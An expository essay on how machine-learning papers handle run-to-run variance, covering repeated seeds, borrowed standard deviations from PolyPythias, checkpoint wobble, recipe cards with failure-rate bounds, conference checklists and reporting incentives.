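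In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested a language model design that predicts the next word in one stream of computation and stores information for later words in another. They compared it with a standard design at five sizes, from 53 million to 1.678 billion parameters. For the main comparison at the largest size, they trained each design on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They also trained the standard model on 47 billion tokens, the amount it needed to match the new one. The extra computation would have been enough to repeat the standard run at least once, but readers probably learned more from the longer run.

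The expense of training is a good argument against repeating every experiment at full size, but a few repeats can save money. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the check that exposed the 7.7-point spread required only "one additional training run". The paper advises running this check before testing changes to the data or recipe. The team had not done so before it built five unnecessary data sets.

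### Repeating only the small models

Monea and colleagues considered it too expensive to repeat runs at every size, so they trained four designs with three seeds each at 131 million parameters, the second-smallest size, on 10 billion tokens. The seeds changed the initial weights and the data order. They report that the eight extra runs took about two thirds as much computation as one standard run at the largest size.

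With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for a mean extends 4.30 standard errors on either side, compared with 1.96 when the spread is known. The differences were still clear. The new design's loss on unseen text was 0.0495 lower than the standard design's (p = 0.0004, one-sided Welch's test) and 0.0153 lower than that of a control with the same extra computation but no separation of the two streams (p = 0.0017).

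These tests apply to the 131-million-parameter models, where the t-values imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.0027. At 1.678 billion parameters, the largest size, the new design beat the standard one by 0.068 in a single pair of runs. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if the standard deviation there were at least about 0.025, nine times the small-scale value, given the threshold of 2.77 standard deviations for two single runs. The lead over the control was only 0.020, which chance could plausibly explain if the standard deviation were 0.0072. That is less than three times the small-scale value, and an estimate from so few runs can be too low by that much even for models of the same size.

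The other sizes provide further evidence, because the lead over the control was between 0.019 and 0.021 at all five. If each run had varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.0027, the leads would have spread more than four times as widely. The noise in these comparisons was therefore probably smaller than the repeated runs suggest, perhaps because both designs used the same seed. But all the main runs were also trained on the data in the same order, and if that order happened to suit the new design, all five leads could be too large.

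Small-scale repeats can also mislead when researchers use the spread carelessly. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a 5.5-million-parameter language model with five sets of initial weights and the same data order. Its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. The paper calls 13.85 ± 0.05 a defensible range for any future comparison, yet two runs of the same model would differ by more than 0.05 about 44% of the time. Two single runs would need to differ by about 0.18 to suggest a real difference between models, allowing for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from five runs.

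### Borrowing the spread from public collections

A researcher with one run of each method can sometimes take the standard deviation from someone else's repeated runs. If that estimate comes from ten runs of a similar model, the two methods' scores must differ by about 3.2 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level (2.26 × √2, where 2.26 is the t-test's cutoff with nine degrees of freedom).

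*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides runs for this kind of use. It added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds of the same size. Individual answers were less consistent, with agreement between seeds of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A borrowed standard deviation may therefore suit a claim about average accuracy, but not one about which questions a model can answer.

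Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, the largest size, and their training loss spiked suddenly. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would fall in the largest group only about 4% of the time. This is modest evidence that training becomes less stable as models get larger. If so, repeated runs of small models would miss the failures that matter most. If one run in five fails, 36% of comparisons between two single runs will include at least one failed run.

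Van der Wal and colleagues also report that measures of how linguistic information develops during training followed very similar paths in models of different sizes, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. They conclude that small models are a good guide to the stability of larger ones. However, these correlations describe the typical course of training, and models of two sizes can share that course while differing greatly in how much their results vary between seeds.

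Spotting failed runs early might save some of the cost of training. Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of the weights to sort the saved versions of each model into five states. The two outlier runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell, and states learned from most of the smaller model sizes also identified them. But reliable predictions of final accuracy needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run then would save only about a sixth of its cost.

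Failure rates also differ between recipes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that only five of eight language model pretraining runs with an ordinary recipe converged. The paper measures how easily people can interpret a model's weights, and broken models can score well on that measure. The researchers therefore excluded runs based only on model quality, before calculating any interpretability scores, and still listed all eight runs.

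For the largest models, there may be no suitable runs from other teams to reuse. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the saved models were not public.

### Checkpoints from a single run

The late checkpoints of one run can vary much less than separate runs do, but the wobble between them can still serve as a rough minimum. A final score consists of the run's general level plus the wobble at the moment training stops, and new runs vary in both:

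run-to-run variance = variance in general level + checkpoint variance

A lead smaller than the variation among the last checkpoints is therefore weak evidence for a method, but a larger lead may still be due to a lucky run. If the learning rate falls close to zero at the end of training, the last checkpoints barely differ, and even this minimum estimate of the variation between runs becomes uninformative. Checkpoints from a stable run also don't reveal rare failures in other runs. In *PolyPythias*, two 410-million-parameter runs went wrong, and nothing in the eight stable runs of that size would have revealed it.

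### Limiting the claim to the trained model

A team with only one run can describe the resulting model without making claims about the method. *Decoupling Perception from Description* states that each training configuration ran once and that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". This approach is accurate, requires no extra training, and is enough for readers who want to use the released model.

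It is less helpful for ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a method to see whether it contributes. Ablations test the method, and with one run per version, researchers can draw conclusions about it only from a large gap. A few well-chosen repeats are worthwhile here. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* retrained only the two sides of one controlled comparison, at 0.5 billion parameters, and that was enough to make a lucky seed a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

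A claim about one model also does not help people who retrain it. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) point out in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* that fine-tuning services run the same recipe for each customer, and that organisations run it again whenever their data change. Each new run may fail. Choi and colleagues trained nine language models to detect false answers, using four amounts of training data and 59 runs of each combination, for a total of 2,124 runs. With one of these recipes, most runs had an accuracy of about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level and several were close to guessing. The mean accuracy lay between the two groups, where there were almost no runs.

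They propose a *recipe card*, which states the required score, the failure rate that the user will tolerate, the number of runs, and how many fell short. It also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. When all n runs succeed, the 95% upper bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 5% for 59 runs and 63% for three. The bound applies only to the recipe and data tested. One recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs after Choi and colleagues adapted it to a related task.

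### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every submission. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced it, the organisers took some of the wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, reports that the item on error bars was a single question in 2021, with variation over random seeds as its example. By 2024 the item had guidelines on sources of variation, methods of calculation and assumptions. ICML, another large conference, still used the short question about seeds in 2024.

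The 2026 NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether a paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance, at least for the experiments that support its main claims. Researchers should state what varies and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. The question itself no longer mentions seeds, so researchers can answer "yes" with error bars calculated from test questions, even if they trained each model only once.

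Researchers may also answer "no" if they give a reason, and the instructions include "it would be too computationally expensive" as an example. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) gives this reason for not repeating its full training runs. It adds that evaluation was consistent across reruns, which shows that the scores are repeatable but not that training is. Another checklist item is whether the paper reports the computation used in each experiment and in the whole project, including failed attempts. Readers can use those figures to judge whether the researchers could have repeated the training.

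### What researchers report

Choi and colleagues examined what publishers say about 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in October 2026. They took the 100 most downloaded models and a random 200 from the rest of the top 5,000. Four had no description. Of the other 296 descriptions, three included results from more than one training run and none included a failure rate. In the random group, 65% listed the training settings and 56% listed the seed, which was usually 42. For two models, the publisher said the released model was the best of three seeds but gave results only for that one.

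Fine-tuning usually costs far less than pretraining, so expense is unlikely to be the main reason for these omissions. Research papers probably report repeated runs more often than model descriptions do, but the audits do not give a current field-wide rate. Bethard's count of 85 papers covers how researchers used seeds, and *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) lists missing information about spread among the problems it found, but covers only one application.

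Researchers who repeat training often stop at three seeds. The table shows how much they can learn from a given number of runs if scores follow a bell curve. The last column applies when no run fails.

| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 9.0 | 78% |
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 2.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 1.2 | 45% |
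| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.7 | 26% |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 0.5 | 14% |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found nearly the same improvement with real scores, as the average interval fell from ±40% of the mean score with three seeds to ±22% with five. The paper describes the benefit of further seeds as small on most tasks, although by the table, going from five seeds to twenty would cut the interval by more than half. It also warns that a few seeds can happen to score close together, which makes the result on a task look more certain than it is.

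Some papers do three training runs but don't report each run's score. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), for example, reports averages and best results over three seeds, but no error bars. Listing all three scores would have required no extra training.

### Incentives

Careful reporting often makes a result look less impressive. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and a team that reports its mean gives up that advantage. Herrmann and colleagues argue that the pressure to publish positive results leads to top scores being rewarded, and that most comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method and are biased towards it. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but a modest result is still less attractive than a record score.

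Herrmann and colleagues recommend treating most machine learning experiments as exploratory, meaning that the experiments suggest ideas for later studies to confirm. This seems a sensible way to present results from a large model trained once. The single run can justify further work on a method, and another team can repeat the comparison when the computation becomes affordable.

Recht doubts that the statistical rules help at all. He argues that no one has shown they improve NeurIPS papers, and that many of the most important advances came from researchers following their intuition. This argument leaves out the ideas that seemed right but failed. Herrmann and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies in which earlier conclusions proved too optimistic, including one in which well-tuned standard LSTMs outperformed newer language models. Recht does accept the original reason for asking about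 seeds, which was to find out whether a result is stable or "wildly variable".
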